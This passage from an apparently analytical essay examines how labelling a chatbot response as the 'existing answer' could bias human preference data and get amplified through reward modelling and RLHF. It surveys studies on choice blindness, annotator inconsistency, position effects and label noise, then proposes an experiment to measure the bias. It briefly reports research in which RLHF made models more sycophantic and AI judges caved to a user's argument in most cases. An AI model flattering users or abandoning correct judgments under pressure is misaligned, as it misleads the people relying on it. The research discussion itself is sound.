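Length is only one reason why people might leave a draft alone. The emissions experiment suggests that they might also fail to notice errors, since participants left 18% of spelling mistakes uncorrected but 69% of the errors that required an understanding of the rules. If chatbot users behaved the same way, and y contained a conceptual error while y′ contained a typing error, the fraction would be 0.31/0.82, or about 0.38. The draft with the conceptual error would then look more than twice as good as it should relative to the other, even though the users were not lazy or attached to it.

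Effort can also have the opposite effect. If deleting is easier than writing, people who edit will shorten texts more readily than they lengthen them. Suppose this makes edits from long to short twice as likely as the balance equation implies. In the last row of the table, the 60 edits become 120, and the short explanation wins 60% of the pairs. The two distortions partly cancel here, but they may not in other cases, so a developer would need to measure both.

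Equal inertia doesn't harm the preference pairs, but it does harm a model trained to imitate the responses users end up with. Misra and colleagues assume that, from any draft, users produce the best possible response with probability at least γ. They prove that one round of editing closes at least a fraction γ of the gap between the model's responses and the ideal ones. If users leave a fraction s of all drafts unedited, the guaranteed fraction falls to (1 − s)γ. For example, if γ is 0.5 and users leave 60% of drafts unedited, the model learns mostly from its own drafts, and the guarantee falls from half the gap to a fifth.

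Misra and colleagues tested something similar with simulated users. A thorough user, again played by a language model, edited each draft to satisfy a full list of preferences. A partial user attended to only some of them each time. The table shows how much a thorough user had to edit the trained models' responses, measured as the number of changed words divided by the length of the response. Lower is better.

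| Task and source of edits | No training | Imitation | Preference | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, thorough user | 0.95 | 0.54 | 1.08 | 0.21 |
| Summaries, partial user | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.83 | 0.36 |
| Emails, thorough user | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Emails, partial user | 0.49 | 0.45 | 0.34 | 0.49 |

Imitation improved summaries a good deal when the edits were thorough but hardly at all when they were partial. Preference training did better than imitation when the edits were partial, as the theory predicts. But in one case it made summaries worse than no training did, and the researchers had to trim responses from some models that kept repeating themselves. No method did best in every comparison. The user who makes partial edits still responds to every draft with preferences in mind, so these results apply to partial edits, not to drafts that nobody edits.

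### Why an unedited answer is weak evidence of approval

The three methods treat an untouched draft differently. Imitation uses it as an example to copy. Preference training can't use it because there is no second text to compare it with. The cost method assigns it a cost of zero, the best result a draft can get.

The value of an unedited draft as evidence of quality depends on how often people leave flawed drafts unedited. A lack of edits is decent evidence that a draft has no spelling mistakes but poor evidence that its reasoning is right, because people miss conceptual errors more often. Suppose 60% of a chatbot's drafts are sound, and users never edit those. If the other 40% contain spelling mistakes, and users miss 18% of them as in the emissions experiment, then 89% of the unedited drafts are sound. If the flaws are conceptual errors and users miss 69%, only 68% of the unedited drafts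 are sound, which is barely better than the 60% the developer could have assumed before anyone read them.

Even a user who reads carefully may accept an answer that is only good enough. Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues point out that when users edit only unsatisfactory drafts, a draft that meets 65% of their preferences can go unedited and be scored the same as one that meets them all. The feedback then gives no signal for further improvement. Other users who leave an answer unedited may have given up on it, or copied it into another program and edited it there.

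The amount of editing is also a rough measure of dissatisfaction. In another example from the same paper, GPT-4o wrote two haiku about hot dogs from identical instructions. Turning the first haiku into the second would take 17 word changes, while turning it into an ordinary sentence would take 16.

When drafts are ranked by how few edits users make, inertia can reverse the ranking. For example, one draft might need 10 changes and another 4. If users leave the first alone 80% of the time because fixing it is tedious, it averages 2 recorded edits. If they leave the second alone 20% of the time, it averages 3.2, so the worse draft ranks higher. A developer can avoid part of this problem by recording approval separately from edits, as Cohere's feedback format does, so that a response someone approved can be distinguished from one that nobody bothered to fix.

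## What studies of AI feedback have and have not tested

Searches of machine-learning preprints have found no direct test of the incumbency effect in chatbot responses, whether the label is "existing", "current" or "new version". These searches would miss work published elsewhere and companies' private tests.

In some related studies, people don't judge which of two responses is better. *The Influence of Prior Discourse on Conversational Agent-Driven Decision-Making* (2025), for example, concerns status quo bias in decisions people make through a chatbot, such as whether to take the restaurant it suggests by default.

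### Labels about a response's history

*Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026) comes closest to showing people a "new version" label, though it is mainly about AI judges, language models that score responses in place of human annotators. When the researchers added a "refinement" marker to answers, indicating that someone had revised them, the AI judge's score fell by 0.57. People also rated the marked answers, to check whether the markers had made them worse. Their average ratings for factual accuracy, logic, completeness and overall quality were between 2.99 and 3.03, and the marked answers were statistically equivalent in quality to the unmarked ones.

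This is some evidence that people ignore such a label when they rate particular qualities. But these people did not have to choose the better response, and a label could still influence that choice when two responses seem equally good.

Researchers could also test people using designs from studies of AI judges. In *Justice or Prejudice?* (2024), a model scores an original answer, a refined version, and the same refined version with its history shown. Any difference between the last two scores therefore comes from the history. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) compares labelled texts with a blind baseline. All ten judges scored texts labelled as their own above texts labelled as another model's. Relative to the baseline, labelling could raise the scores of "own" texts, lower the scores of others, or do both.

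*A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024) comes closest to testing the incumbency effect as defined. It gives a model two options, labels one as the status quo, then switches the label to the other, and counts a bias if the model prefers whichever option has the label. A human version would need annotators to choose between chatbot responses. The results for models can't replace a human test, because the refinement marker changed the AI judge's scores but not people's ratings.

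### Defending a response one did not choose

*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) adapted a method from research on choice blindness, in which an experimenter secretly swaps what a person chose and sees whether they notice. In the original experiment, people chose between photographs of faces. They noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time, and explained choices they had never made.

Wu's 50 online participants each compared 20 pairs of responses from a public Anthropic dataset. For ten of the pairs, a new page then showed one response alone, under the heading "You selected this response as the better one", and asked for a reason. On four of those ten pages, the response shown was the one they had rejected.

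Participants objected to only 18 of the 200 swaps, so 91% went undetected. For example, one participant had chosen a response that mentioned Venus and the Devil in explaining why Lucifer is called the morning star. The page then showed the other response, which wrongly calls Lucifer a planet, and the participant praised it for "specific and accurate information".

Two language models coded the reasons independently and agreed on every one. They counted a swap as detected only if the person explicitly said they had not selected this response, so complaints about its quality did not count. Four other model raters then worked out which response each reason was about. Wu reports that people checked all these classifications and three more model raters reviewed some of them.

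| What the participant wrote | Share of 200 swaps |
|---|---|
| Objected that this was the wrong response | 9% |
| Gave reasons that fit the response they had chosen | 34.5% |
| Gave reasons that fit the response on the page | 21% |
| Wrote something too vague to tell | 35.5% |

Only about a fifth of the reasons clearly defended the substituted text. Eleven participants objected at least once, and nine others never objected but described the swap in a questionnaire afterwards. The 91% therefore measures how often participants did not object, and probably overstates how often the swap fooled them.

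Wu argues that it doesn't matter for training whether people miss the swap or notice it and stay silent, because both produce the same corrupted signal. In this experiment, however, participants clicked on their preferred response before the swap, and a developer would normally store that click. The swap could corrupt the data only if the developer also used the written reasons or let people revise their choice. Wu did not ask participants to choose again, so the study does not show that any stored label, or anyone's preference, changed.

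A second choice might well have changed, since Wu cites earlier experiments in which swapping people's choices between faces influenced their later choices. If annotators saw both responses again after the justification page and chose again, researchers could measure how far people stick with a response because they believe they already picked it. That effect would still differ from the effect of an "existing answer" label, since the label doesn't mean that the annotator picked the response.

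Wu's participants agreed with the dataset's stored labels only 56.1% of the time (guessing would give 50%). The dataset's own researchers and annotators agreed about 63% of the time. If one response in each pair is better, and the participants and the original annotators independently pick it equally often, then 56.1% agreement means each group is right about 67% of the time (0.67 × 0.67 + 0.33 × 0.33 is about 0.56). Many of these pairs must have been close or hard to judge, so the way a response was labeled could decide which one people chose.

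Wu also tested fifteen AI judges, most of them now outdated. Nine almost always corrected a calm but false statement about which response they had preferred. But when the experimenter argued that the other response was much better, the models agreed in a median 91.4% of cases.

### Absent, constructed and stable preferences

The effect of a label probably depends on what kind of preference the annotator has. Ghafouri and colleagues distinguish people who have no preference, people who construct one on the spot and people who have a stable one. They also allow for errors, such as not reading the response.

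One annotator, for instance, scored the same friendly reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on different occasions. No obvious preference would explain this. Another gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, perhaps because neutrality seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second. Ghafouri and colleagues examined 44 cases in which someone's scores for an identical response differed by at least 15 points. They attributed 25 to absent preferences, 14 to constructed preferences, four to errors and one to a genuine but unsettled preference. They selected only inconsistent ratings and interpreted each one themselves, so these figures don't show how common each type is.

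An annotator without a preference might choose between responses simply by using the "existing answer" label. If the annotator is still forming a preference, the label could change which considerations come to mind, for example by prompting them to look for a reason to replace the existing answer. The label should be less likely to change a stable preference. Nobody has tested these predictions with such labels.

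One reply to the whole argument is that constructed preferences still contain useful information. An annotator who prefers A to B in 75% of contexts has a weak preference for A, and it is reasonable to train on that preference. Ghafouri and colleagues agree, except when people have no preference or when their answers vary with features the model should not learn, such as wording or order.

An "existing answer" label would usually be a feature of this second kind. Averaging over contexts removes its influence only if the contexts vary. In the invented example from the first section, A won 68% of the votes as the incumbent and 52% as the challenger, an average of 60%. If every annotator sees A as the incumbent, collecting more votes only gives a more precise estimate of 68%.

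#### What the harm ratings show

Ghafouri and colleagues also analysed *PluriHarms* (2026), a dataset in which 100 annotators rated the harmfulness of 150 prompts from 0 to 100. According to their abstract, removing highly inconsistent annotators flips the majority harm classification for 18.6% of prompts and shifts mean ratings by more than 13 points.

The detailed results support smaller numbers than the published 13 points and 18.6%. The 13 points are the gap between the more consistent half of the annotators and the less consistent half. If the halves are equal in size, removing the less consistent one would raise the overall mean by only about 6.6 points. The appendix reports 17 flipped prompts when only consistent annotators vote, and 11 when only inconsistent ones do. Seventeen out of 150 is 11.3%, and the 18.6% seems to come from adding the two counts.

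The measure of inconsistency is debatable too, because it rises when someone's ratings vary a lot among different prompts on the same theme. An annotator who carefully separates mild requests from severe ones could therefore look inconsistent, while one who rates everything on the theme as harmful looks consistent. This might partly explain why "consistent" annotators gave higher harm ratings.

Their comparison of different wordings is more relevant to labels. In it, the same annotators rated two versions of what the researchers judged to be the same request.

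| Request | Average harm rating for each wording | Annotators whose two ratings differed by more than 30 points |
|---|---|---|
| Education of Goldman Sachs executives | 6.2 and 6.2 | 5.0% |
| Finding weaknesses in an app | 48.2 and 49.3 | 22.2% |
| Overriding a reactor's safety systems | 79.6 and 64.7 | 24.2% |

Individual annotators were about equally inconsistent on the app and the reactor. Their changes on the app cancelled out and the average barely moved, but more of their changes on the reactor went in the same direction, so the average moved by 15 points. An incumbency effect would shift the average in a similar way. Part of the 15-point change may be reasonable, though, since one version mentions "ignoring alarms" and the other mentions maximising power output.

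A follow-up survey asked 15 people to rate two such pairs of prompts. The average shift was 17.7 points, and one of the two differences was statistically significant. About 13% of participants, or two people, changed a rating by 15 points or more. These results are hard to reconcile, because the reported average and spread imply that one pair shifted by about 26 points. That would require both of those people to move across nearly the whole scale and everyone else to move almost 15 points in the same direction. Even without this problem, two pairs of prompts would be too few to estimate how much wording usually matters.

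People also change their preferences when the comparison stays the same. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants compared the same chatbot responses again after three days, without seeing their earlier answers. They preferred the same response in 68% of 75 comparisons. Slight preferences were so unstable that the researchers used only the strong ones to test their models. To show an incumbency effect, an experimenter who changed the label between two such sessions would have to find that choices moved towards the incumbent more often than away from it. Finding only that 32% of choices changed would not be evidence of the effect, because that many changed in this study without a change of label.

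### Displaying scores, training people and rewording the question

In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) changed what people saw or learned before they compared two options. The options were short paths a delivery vehicle took through a simple computer game, and everyone learned the same scoring rules. People could judge a path by the points it collected or by the quality of the vehicle's decisions. For instance, a vehicle that turns back for a coin may collect more points on the stretch shown than one that heads for its destination, but make a worse decision.

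In one experiment, some participants saw how many points each path had collected, others saw how far each path fell short of the best possible decisions, and a control group saw neither. The researchers did not tell anyone to use the numbers, but each group that saw one made choices that fitted that measure better than the control group's choices did. Each group had about 40 people.

Training people to judge paths by one of the two measures also made them follow it more closely in the same game. In a new game, only the lesson about points still clearly affected their choices. The researchers suspect that the other lesson was too tiring. These groups had ten people each.

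Changing only the question had smaller effects. Groups of nine people answered one of these:

- "Which path do you prefer?"
- "Which path has better immediate outcomes?"
- "Which path reflects better decision-making?"

Only the question about immediate outcomes produced a statistically significant shift towards the intended measure. In a version of the game with an element of chance, the question "Which path do you prefer to start with?" significantly shifted people's choices towards a measure other than the one the researchers intended. A developer who labels a response "current answer" may likewise misjudge how annotators will interpret the label.

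These experiments show that a display can change recorded preferences even when everyone knows the same scoring rules. But the numbers described the paths accurately, whereas an "existing answer" label may give no information about a response. The experiments also used small groups and a game rather than text.

In related work on text, *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) found that when annotators had to check responses for specific errors, their overall ratings reflected those errors more closely. Asking people to correct an existing answer might therefore make them give its mistakes more weight and favor it less.

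### Beliefs about the system being trained

The label "new version" may also change what annotators believe about the model behind a response. In *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025) tested whether beliefs about a system's ability affect preferences. They told participants that their answers would help improve a self-driving car. Before making any choices, one group watched the car drive well, another watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a third saw no video.

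Everyone then compared 15 pairs of clips. All the clips showed legal driving, but one in each pair was faster and the other more cautious. A fast manoeuvre may be good for a skilled car to copy but dangerous for a less skilled one, so it can make sense to take the car's ability into account.

People who saw the crash preferred cautious driving more than people who saw the good driving did. The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.015) but small. If one person were drawn at random from each group, the one who saw the crash would give the more cautious answers about two times in three, ignoring ties. Neither group differed significantly from the group that saw no video, so it is unclear which video caused the difference.

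The analysis kept only 138 of the 259 people recruited, and only the answers they gave with extremely high confidence. Filtering by confidence could distort the comparison if the videos also changed how confident people felt. For example, someone who had seen the crash might have been sure only about the cautious clips.

The videos gave people the same belief about the car in both clips. A version label gives them information about only one of the responses, so it could affect their choice more directly.

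### Which response people see first

Researchers have measured the effect of screen position more directly than that of any other feature in this section, because they can swap two responses without changing their text. *PARIKSHA* (2024), a study of responses in several languages, repeated 10% of the comparisons with the options reversed. People's answers were more than 90% consistent on average, so they rarely changed their choices, whether because of position or for other reasons.

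Uneven results in a dataset are weaker evidence. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) reports that annotators preferred Response 2 in 41.6% of tasks and Response 1 in 36.5%, with most of the gap coming from slight preferences. The text people read last may have made a stronger impression, but stronger models may also have written Response 2 more often. Response 2 also came out ahead, by 39.3% to 33.9%, when annotators scored each response for helpfulness. This gap is about the same size, which suggests that asking for a direct comparison added no further advantage for the second position. The later HelpSteer3 dataset showed almost no average preference for either position.

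In programming tools, a completion's position can suggest that it is the existing code. *Copilot Arena* (2025) describes an extension that shows programmers two new code completions, one above the other. Its layout imitates Git Diff, which many programmers use to compare current code with an incoming change, so some users might read the top completion as the existing one, although neither is. The extension randomises the order, which stops this from favouring one model over another, but randomising can't show whether users favour the top completion because it is first or because it looks like current code.

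Users may also accept the first completion without properly looking at the second. *Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation* (2026) therefore kept only the Copilot Arena votes in which the user accepted the second completion. This removes many careless votes, but also every careful vote for the first completion. Because the second completion wins every remaining comparison, researchers cannot use the filtered data to estimate how much position mattered.

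Position effects occur among crowdworkers. In *Aggregation of pairwise comparisons with reduction of biases*, Bugakova, Fedorova and colleagues (2019) added such factors to a Bradley–Terry-type model and obtained more accurate rankings.

### How close each study comes

The table ranks the main studies by how closely they resemble a direct test. The most important criterion is whether people learned something about a response's history, followed by whether they judged chatbot responses, and then whether they chose between two options.

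| Study | What the researchers varied | What they measured | What a direct test would change |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Inside the Unfair Judge* | A "refinement" marker | People's ratings of an answer's quality | Have people choose between an existing and a new response |
| Wu | Which response the page presented as the person's own choice | Written reasons and objections | Ask for a choice after the label appears |
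| *PARIKSHA* | The order of two responses | Whether people gave the same answer again | Swap an "existing" label instead of the order |
| Dandekar and colleagues | Beliefs about a car's ability | Choices between driving clips | Use chatbot responses and label only one of them |
| Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues | Displayed scores, training and question wording | Choices between paths in a game | Use chatbot responses and a label that contains no score |
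| Ghafouri and colleagues, wording survey | The wording of a prompt | Ratings of harm | Keep the text fixed and change only the label |
| *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* | Which option had the status quo mark | Language models' preferences | Use human annotators and chatbot responses |

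## What a shifted label does to the reward model and the trained model

Even without measuring the incumbency effect, we can work out how an effect of a given size would influence training. The result depends largely on how the developer decides which response is the incumbent.

### Adding incumbency to the Bradley–Terry model

One extra term brings the label into the Bradley–Terry model:

P(A over B) = σ(r(A) − r(B) + γz)

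Here z is +1 if A is the incumbent and −1 if B is, and γ (gamma) is the advantage of being the incumbent. In a fresh pair, z is 0, so the formula reduces to the usual one.

Samuelson and Zeckhauser extrapolated a 59 to 41 split from students' choices. If annotators' votes between two equally good responses split the same way in the incumbent's favour, then γ = ln(0.59/0.41), or about 0.36, and the label multiplies the incumbent's odds of winning by about 1.44. The real γ for annotators could be smaller, zero or negative.

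Sports statisticians use the same kind of term for home advantage. *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model* traces it to a 1977 model by Davidson and Beaver, in which playing at home multiplies every team's strength by the same amount. Using a single γ for all responses is a simplification. *Paired comparison models with strength-dependent ties and order effects* (Glickman, 2025) proposes a model for chess in which order effects can be larger for stronger players. An "existing answer" label might likewise help a polished response more than a clumsy one.

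*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022) proves that, for systems that learn from human demonstrations, arbitrarily small mistakes in the assumed model of human choice can cause large errors in the learned reward. Under further assumptions, the reward error grows at most in proportion to the mistake. In the paper's experiments, more accurate human models consistently gave smaller reward errors.

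### Random and fixed incumbents

Suppose a coin toss decides which response is labeled the incumbent in each comparison. With γ at 0.36, a response that would win 70% of the time with no label on either response wins 77% as the incumbent and 62% as the challenger. Its average win rate is 69.5%, and the best-fitting score gap shrinks only from 0.85 to 0.82. The label therefore barely changes the score gap, even if the developer has no record of which response had it.

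Suppose a developer compares a new model with the one already in use and always presents the older model's response as the current answer. The table shows how often the newer response wins under each arrangement.

| Fresh pair | Coin toss picks the incumbent | Older model is always the incumbent |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50.0% | 41.0% |
| 55% | 54.8% | 45.9% |
| 59% | 58.7% | 50.0% |
| 70% | 69.5% | 61.9% |
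| 90% | 89.5% | 86.2% |

When the same response is always labeled as the existing one, an equally good newer response wins only 41% of comparisons, and one that would win 59% without the label appears to be tied. The label reverses the result for every newer response that would otherwise win between 50% and 59%.

### Why more labels cannot separate bias from quality

When the newer model wins 41% of comparisons against a fixed incumbent, at least three explanations fit equally well:

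- The two models are equally good, and γ is 0.36.
- The newer model's responses are worse by 0.36 on the score scale, and the label has no effect.
- The newer model's responses are better by 0.20, and γ is 0.56.

The votes depend only on the quality difference minus γ. Adding the same number to γ and to all the newer model's scores therefore changes no predicted vote, so the developer can't separate γ from the quality difference, however many labels it collects.

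*BA-DPO* (Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi, 2026) proves a general version of this result. In its model, each annotator has a personal bias towards responses with some attribute, such as greater length. If the annotators' comparisons overlap enough, the developer can infer from their votes how much more biased one annotator is than another, but never the average bias. With fixed incumbents, the attribute is that a response came from the older model. The developer could learn that one annotator favours current answers more than a colleague does, but not whether the first is biased towards them or the second against them.

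Sports leagues avoid this problem by having each team play both at home and away. The corresponding condition in causal inference is positivity, which requires each treatment to have some chance of occurring. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (2025) adapts such conditions to preference data. Always presenting the older model's response as the existing one violates positivity, because that model's responses never appear as challengers.

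### When the reward model can learn the shift

The reward model is not given the label, so it can learn to favour responses presented as the existing one only if their text differs recognisably from that of the alternatives. If the label is assigned at random, there is no such difference and the shift averages out. If the older model's response always gets the label, the outcome depends on how distinctive that model's writing is.

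Models' writing is often distinctive enough for a classifier to identify which model wrote a text. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (2025), Sun, Yin and colleagues trained classifiers to do this. With five leading chatbots, accuracy was 97.1%, compared with 20% for guessing, and it stayed above 90% even after another model had rephrased or translated the texts. With four sizes of the same model, accuracy fell to 59.8%, compared with 25% for guessing. A simpler classifier in *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?* (2026) identified the model's family from a single output 80.4% of the time, and the individual model 49.6% of the time.

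A rough calculation shows how this limits what a reward model can learn. It assumes that the two models are equally good, the older one is always the incumbent, and γ is 0.36. It also assumes that the reward model can detect only whether a response looks like the older model's work, and does so as accurately as the classifiers that Sun and colleagues trained for pairs of sources. The last column gives the bonus the reward model would learn to add to responses that look like the older model's.

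| The two sources | Classifier accuracy | Learned bonus |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT and Claude | 99.3% | 0.36 |
| One model before and after instruction training | 96.8% | 0.36 |
| Two similar sizes of one model | 63.1% | 0.18 |
| One model with two ways of sampling its words | 50.0% | 0 |

The last row resembles a regenerated answer, where the same model usually writes both texts. An incumbency effect could then change many individual labels but leave the reward model with little to learn. Comparing old and new model versions is probably closer to one of the rows above, depending on how much the new version's training changed its writing.

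Training favours any feature that predicts the votes, so a reward model can learn to favour a source's style without being trained to identify sources. *Selective Tie Learning* (Moya, Matlia and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways a feature unrelated to quality can gain influence. The feature may differ on average between winners and losers, as the older model's style would if incumbents won more often. It may also correlate with a real difference in quality, so that the reward model attributes part of that difference to the feature. Both depend on how the developer collected the comparisons, so collecting more in the same way doesn't help. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) lists sensitivity to model style and to answer position among the documented biases in reward models.

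Once the reward model has learned the bonus, it applies the bonus to unlabelled responses too, so training pulls the new chatbot back towards its predecessor's way of writing. But the reward model can learn only the part of the bias that annotators share. If half of them favoured incumbents and the other half favoured challengers equally strongly, the two effects would largely cancel out.

### Experiments with flipped labels

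Training reward models on deliberately damaged labels gives some idea of how much bad feedback they can tolerate. Wu did this with the 160,800 training pairs in the Anthropic dataset used in the choice-blindness study. In each run, Wu swapped the "chosen" and "rejected" responses in a random subset of the pairs. Wu tested two reward models, with 86 million and 2 billion parameters, both small by current standards.

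Wu measured the margin, the average amount by which the chosen response outscored the rejected one in test pairs whose labels had not been flipped. The margin halved when 16.3% of the training labels were flipped for the smaller model and 32.6% for the larger one. Accuracy, the share of test pairs in which the chosen response scored higher, was much less sensitive, so a developer who tracked only accuracy could easily miss the damage. With 10% of labels flipped, the smaller model lost only 0.9 percentage points of accuracy, although it changed its preference in 11% of pairs. With 30% flipped, it lost 4.5 points and changed its preference in 20% of pairs.

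The effect also depended on which labels were wrong. In two further tests, Wu flipped 30% of labels, choosing the pairs with either the widest or the narrowest margins. Flipping the clear pairs preserved most of the margin, while flipping the close ones nearly eliminated it. The smaller model changed its preference in 23% of test pairs in the first case and 40% in the second. An incumbent label also has its largest effect on close pairs. With γ at 0.36, being the challenger lowers a response's share of the votes by 9 points if it deserves 50%, but by only about 4 if it deserves 90%.

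Even so, random flips are a poor substitute for a shift in one direction. If a share s of labels is flipped at random, a response that deserves a share p of the votes receives

p(1 − s) + (1 − p)s

As long as s is below one half, this moves p towards 50% without crossing it. If a tenth of the labels are flipped at random, a newer response that deserves 55% of the votes gets 54% and still wins. Against a fixed incumbent it gets 46% and loses, although the "existing" label has changed only about 9 votes in 100. With enough data, random flips mostly shrink the margins without changing the ranking, which fits the small drop in accuracy that Wu found. A fixed incumbent can reverse the ranking of close pairs and create a margin of 0.36 between two equally good models.

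Accuracy could be even less informative in practice. Wu tested on labels that had not been flipped, but a developer's test labels usually come from the same screens as the training labels and share their bias. Ferrara and colleagues found a similar problem with length: an ordinary trained model predicted annotators' choices correctly in 64.0% of test pairs whose responses differed greatly in length, but accuracy was 52.6% after a correction for the annotators' preference for long answers. Part of that preference may have been justified, but the comparison shows that removing a bias can make a model look worse on biased labels.

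Wu's percentages are also in addition to errors already in the dataset, and estimates of those vary widely. Wu infers an error rate of 10–15% from the 63% agreement between the dataset's researchers and its annotators, though if both groups made independent mistakes at the same rate, that agreement would imply about 25%. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) gives an estimate of 39%. It also notes that people disagree more about ambiguous requests, whereas Wu's main experiment spread the flips evenly.

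*Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) also reports that reward models tolerate random labels fairly well. They scored 80.4% on a public benchmark when a quarter of the labels were random and 75.7% when half were. Scores barely changed under "systematic shift noise", a kind of calibration error. This is only weak evidence that favouring the existing response would do little harm, because badly calibrated ratings don't necessarily favour one side of a comparison.

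### How training amplifies a small offset

When the developer trains the chatbot on the reward model's scores, a penalty discourages it from moving too far from the starting model. In the ideal case, the result is

π(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β)

where π_ref(y|x) is the probability that the starting model answers request x with response y, π(y|x) is the probability after training, and β is the strength of the penalty. For two responses to the same request, this gives

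π(A|x) / π(B|x) = [π_ref(A|x) / π_ref(B|x)] · exp((r(A) − r(B))/β)

A bonus of 0.36 for A therefore multiplies the odds of A over B by exp(0.36/β). The table uses the unrounded value, 0.364, and assumes the starting model uses the older and newer styles equally often.

| β | Change in odds | Responses in the older style after training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4-fold | 59% |
| 0.5 | 2.1-fold | 67% |
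| 0.2 | 6.2-fold | 86% |
| 0.1 | 38-fold | 97% |

The trained model reproduces the annotators' 59 to 41 split at β = 1. At β = 0.1, the value Ferrara and colleagues used, it writes almost entirely in the older style, although neither style is better.

The same formula amplifies real differences in quality, so under strong optimisation the bias can decide which style the model mostly uses when the two are close in quality, but has little effect when one is clearly better. If the newer style would win 70% of the votes on quality alone, the model trained at β = 0.1 uses it more than 99% of the time, even with the bonus for the older style. If the newer style would win 55%, the bonus cuts its share of the model's responses from 88% to 16%.

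The 38-fold figure depends on several assumptions:

- The older model's responses are recognisable, and the reward model learns the full bonus.
- The developer doesn't rescale the scores before training.
- Training reaches the ideal result in the formula.
- The starting model already gives both kinds of response some probability.

The trained model's share of older-style responses also depends on the starting model's share, because the formula multiplies odds. If only 1% of the starting model's responses were in the older style, a 38-fold increase in odds would raise the share to 28%.

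#### The same calculation for other biases

In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) work through a similar calculation for annotators under sustained stress. If stress affects a fifth of the judgments and shifts those by 15 points, it shifts the overall preference by 3 points, for example from 50% to 53%. That is a score difference of 0.12 in the Bradley–Terry model, which would multiply the odds by about 3.3 at β = 0.1. An incumbency effect would have the same result if a third of the labels came from screens with a fixed incumbent and the rest from fresh pairs, because the 9-point shift would average out to 3 points.

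Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk offer this as a hypothesis, with illustrative numbers but no measurements. They also note that shared working conditions can make annotators' errors correlated. In one of their examples, 1,000 annotators provide only as much information as 48 independent ones, which would make the shift harder to measure.

In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) tested whether such a bias shifts a model's behaviour in the same direction. For each of many requests containing a user's mistaken belief, they generated 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. Public reward models gave the agreeing responses higher average scores for about 30–40% of the requests. The researchers then had a model write several new responses to each request and kept the one with the highest score. Choosing from more responses made the selected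 answers more sycophantic on the requests where agreement had scored higher, and less sycophantic on the rest.

This selection method can amplify even a tiny bonus. If four responses are otherwise tied and each is equally likely to be in either style, a response in the favoured style wins whenever there is at least one, which happens 15 times in 16. In practice, differences in quality would often outweigh a small bonus.

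#### How much amplification happens in practice

Experiments by Ferrara and colleagues can be used to check the size of the effect. The researchers added signatures to chatbot responses and simulated 60 annotators who were given preferences for certain names. When two responses differed only in the name, the simulated annotators favoured names coded as female by 0.95 on the score scale and names coded as Black by 0.70. The researchers then trained a small model at β = 0.1 with direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the chatbot on preference labels without a separate reward model but ideally gives the same result as training with one.

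| Names favoured | Probability before training | After training | Change in odds | Change predicted by the formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coded as female | 0.50 | 0.96 | about 27-fold | about 13,000-fold |
| Coded as Black | 0.52 | 0.99 | about 100-fold | about 1,100-fold |

The bias grew a great deal, but on a logarithmic scale the changes were only about a third and two-thirds of what the formula predicts. The researchers trained the model for only 1,000 steps, which may explain much of the shortfall. If an incumbency effect fell short by the same proportions, the 38-fold change would shrink to between about 3.5-fold and 11-fold, which would still raise an even split to between 78% and 92%.

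The effect of a bias on the trained model also depends on which feature the bias favours. In a dataset with 227 real annotators, Ferrara and colleagues found that votes favoured much longer responses and responses with Markdown formatting, such as headings and lists, about equally strongly. After DPO, the small model's average answer grew from 289 to 385 tokens (words or parts of words), but the share of answers with Markdown rose only from 58% to 62%, within the margin of error. One possible reason is that 59% of the judgments involved a large difference in length, while only 26% involved a difference in formatting. An incumbency effect might therefore change a chatbot more if the old and new models differ mainly in length rather than formatting.

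## How to measure the effect and decide whether to remove it

The label's effect on training depends on the size of the incumbent's advantage, γ. Measuring γ would require an ordinary annotation task with the label assigned at random, and anywhere from a few hundred to several thousand judgments.

Ai, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran a roughly similar experiment on advertising in *LLMAdBench*. They inserted the same advertisement at four places in each of 258 chatbot answers, and people compared the versions in pairs, once with the advertisement marked as sponsored and once without the mark. With the mark, people preferred the advertisement nearer the end of the answer than they did without it. A label can therefore change which of two nearly identical texts people prefer. However, the sponsorship label told people something relevant about the text, and the label "existing answer" may not.

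### Four versions of one task

To measure the incumbency effect, researchers would take many pairs of responses and randomly assign each judgment to one of four versions, or arms:

- **Fresh pair:** the annotator compares A and B without labels.
- **A incumbent:** A carries the label "current answer" and B the label "possible replacement".
- **B incumbent:** the labels are the other way round.
- **Edit:** the annotator sees one response, presented as the current answer, and accepts or rewrites it. Half the annotators get A and half get B.

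In the first three arms, a separate coin toss decides which response goes on the left. Both responses appear at the same time and stay on screen for the same minimum time before annotators can answer. Neither answer is preselected, each takes one click, and the screen describes both texts as the work of an AI model. Annotators can also answer "same". In the edit arm, rewriting always takes more effort than accepting, so that arm measures the combined effect of the label and the extra effort.

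| Compare | To estimate |
|---|---|
| A's share as incumbent and as challenger | The incumbency effect |
| A's share as incumbent and in the fresh pair | How much its own label helps A |
| A's share in the fresh pair and as challenger | How much B's label hurts A |
| The share of "same" answers with and without labels | Whether labels make people less willing to name a winner |
| Wins for the left-hand and right-hand responses | The position effect |

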